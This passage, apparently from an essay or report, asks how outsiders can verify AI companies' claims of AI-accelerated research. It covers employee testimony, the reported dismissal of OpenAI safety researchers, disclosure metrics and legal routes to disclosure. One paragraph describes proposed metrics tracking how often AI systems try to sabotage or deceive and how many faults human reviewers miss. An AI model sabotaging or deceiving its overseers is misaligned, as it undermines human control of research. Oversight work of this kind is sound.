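The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. This suggests that they disagree mainly about how quickly it will improve, and that the disagreement does not come from employees having seen abilities that the public has not. Employees may still have private knowledge of the trend. Anthropic could test this by asking new recruits the same questions before they see any internal results, and again a year later. If recruits came to expect faster progress during that year, that would be better evidence of such knowledge than high expectations alone, because self-selection would already have affected their first answers. Anthropic would also have to include recruits who had left, since doubters might leave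 first.

Employees can also expose a false claim if they feel free to speak. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was Korbak's way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

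Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the policies. A company needs some rules about confidential information, and an employee could break them while doing useful safety work. But the effect on other employees depends less on why OpenAI acted than on what those employees think would happen to them. The three researchers wrote that they feared what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

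If that is right, employees' silence has become weaker evidence. Suppose there would normally be a 50 per cent chance of an employee saying publicly that a company was exaggerating its progress, if it was, and that nobody would object to an honest claim. Silence would then have a likelihood ratio of 2 in the company's favour. If fear of dismissal cut the chance of anyone speaking to 10 per cent, the ratio would fall to 1.1. That fear would also make outside evaluators' work harder, because they rely on employees to tell them which records matter.

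### What outsiders should ask for

The most useful requests are for numbers that a company already has and that would be awkward to invent. In their paper on the economics of recursive self-improvement, Cunningham and colleagues list the information they would like and consider three items most important: how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient inside the companies; how research spending divides between people, data, experiments and running AI systems as researchers; and how much the models themselves contribute, measured for example by the share of technical advances that AI produces.

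The largest gap in the public data is the share of spending that goes on running AI researchers. The strength of the loop in Cunningham and colleagues' model depends heavily on this share, but they found no public data on it. The figure would be fairly hard to fake, because a company that inflated one share of its budget would have to shrink another, and an auditor could compare the shares with records of chip use.

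Cunningham and colleagues would also like companies to publish the training compute of their models since 2024, which would help outsiders estimate how much progress came from better algorithms. They want staff numbers to distinguish researchers from engineers, and senior people from junior ones. They also want companies to report how well AI does at real problems in training language models, and how those results change with spending on agents, people or both.

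Some of what outsiders need to know does not exist in any company's records. To learn how well researchers can replace compute, a company would have to randomly vary how many researchers and how much compute each team gets, which is expensive. Cunningham and colleagues instead suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both.

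This version requires more accurate guesses than most managers could make. In Whitfill and Wu's model with equal weights, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by 33 per cent if researchers are a poor substitute for compute (σ = 0.5) and by 46 per cent if they are a good one (σ = 2). Asking about ten times as many researchers would be better, because the answers should then be 80 per cent and 330 per cent, though managers would have less experience to draw on.

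Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, several of which overlap with this list. They consider it relatively straightforward for companies to report how many researchers they employ, what they use their chips for, and what share of research spending goes on compute. A rise in compute's share could be a sign of automation, although more expensive chips would also raise it. Several of the other metrics concern whether people still control the research. Companies would record how often AI takes part in major decisions, how many faults human reviewers miss, and how often AI systems try to sabotage or deceive. Chan and colleagues recommend using several metrics together because none is reliable alone. For example, if AI took part in more major decisions and more of its work was faulty, that would be more worrying than either change alone.

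They expect companies to object to publishing some of these figures, and suggest that governments collect them confidentially and perhaps publish industry-wide totals. Totals would protect secrets less well than in a larger industry, because each of the handful of frontier developers could subtract its own figure and learn a good deal about the rest.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) criticises these metrics as lagging proxies, which change only after automation has happened, and points out that Chan and colleagues do not set a level at which automation becomes excessive. Without one, a company can publish worrying numbers and carry on. But setting a level also gives the company a motive to report a number just below it, as Anthropic's threshold for a doubling did. Outsiders should therefore ask for the estimate and its range, not just whether the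 company thinks it has passed the level.

Outsiders can collect some evidence without a company's help. Chan and colleagues propose that independent groups estimate staff numbers and chip use from public sources, as Epoch AI does. *Comprehension Audits* examines how human review has changed in leading open-source AI projects, where anyone can inspect the code. Even a little of this evidence deserves considerable weight because no company selected it, though open projects may automate more slowly than secretive projects.

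### What the law can make companies disclose

California and the European Union require frontier developers to disclose some information, but neither makes them publish how much AI speeds up their research. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. The fine for a violation can reach $1 million, which is small compared with Anthropic's revenue.

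Companies may redact trade secrets from the documents they publish under the California law, but they must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years. The retention rule makes it harder to destroy embarrassing evidence. The law also protects employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers to their managers, the state's attorney general or federal authorities, but it doesn't cover reports to private evaluators such as METR.

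The EU's AI Act gives a regulator more direct access. Developers must keep technical documentation on their general-purpose models, including the computing power used for training, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that refuse or supply misleading information up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. So European officials could already obtain the training compute of recent models, one item on Cunningham and colleagues' list, though they would have to keep trade secrets confidential. The Act does not apply to research on a model before the company puts it on the market, and an acceleration would begin during that research.

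In the United States, Mowshowitz has endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks lawmakers should want the full METR report and whatever else the company knows. A subpoena would get around the company's objection to voluntary disclosure, because trade secrecy does not entitle a company to refuse one from Congress. Byrne's committee is in a weaker position. The House of Commons lets it order documents, but the committee can do little to enforce such an order, especially against a company based abroad.

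The unredacted report would let lawmakers check whether METR's conclusions follow from what METR saw. Lawmakers still could not tell whether Anthropic had given METR accurate and complete data, so a subpoena should also cover the underlying records and Anthropic's internal messages about them. Messages from before employees expected outsiders to read them are especially valuable, because the employees were not trying to impress investors or reassure a regulator.

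Lawmakers would need experts to interpret the material and strict rules to keep it from competitors. A second evaluator could examine the same records under those rules and publish whether it agrees with METR. Anthropic could arrange a similar review without a subpoena. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in its governance, had the authority to order an outside review of the August report but had not done so.
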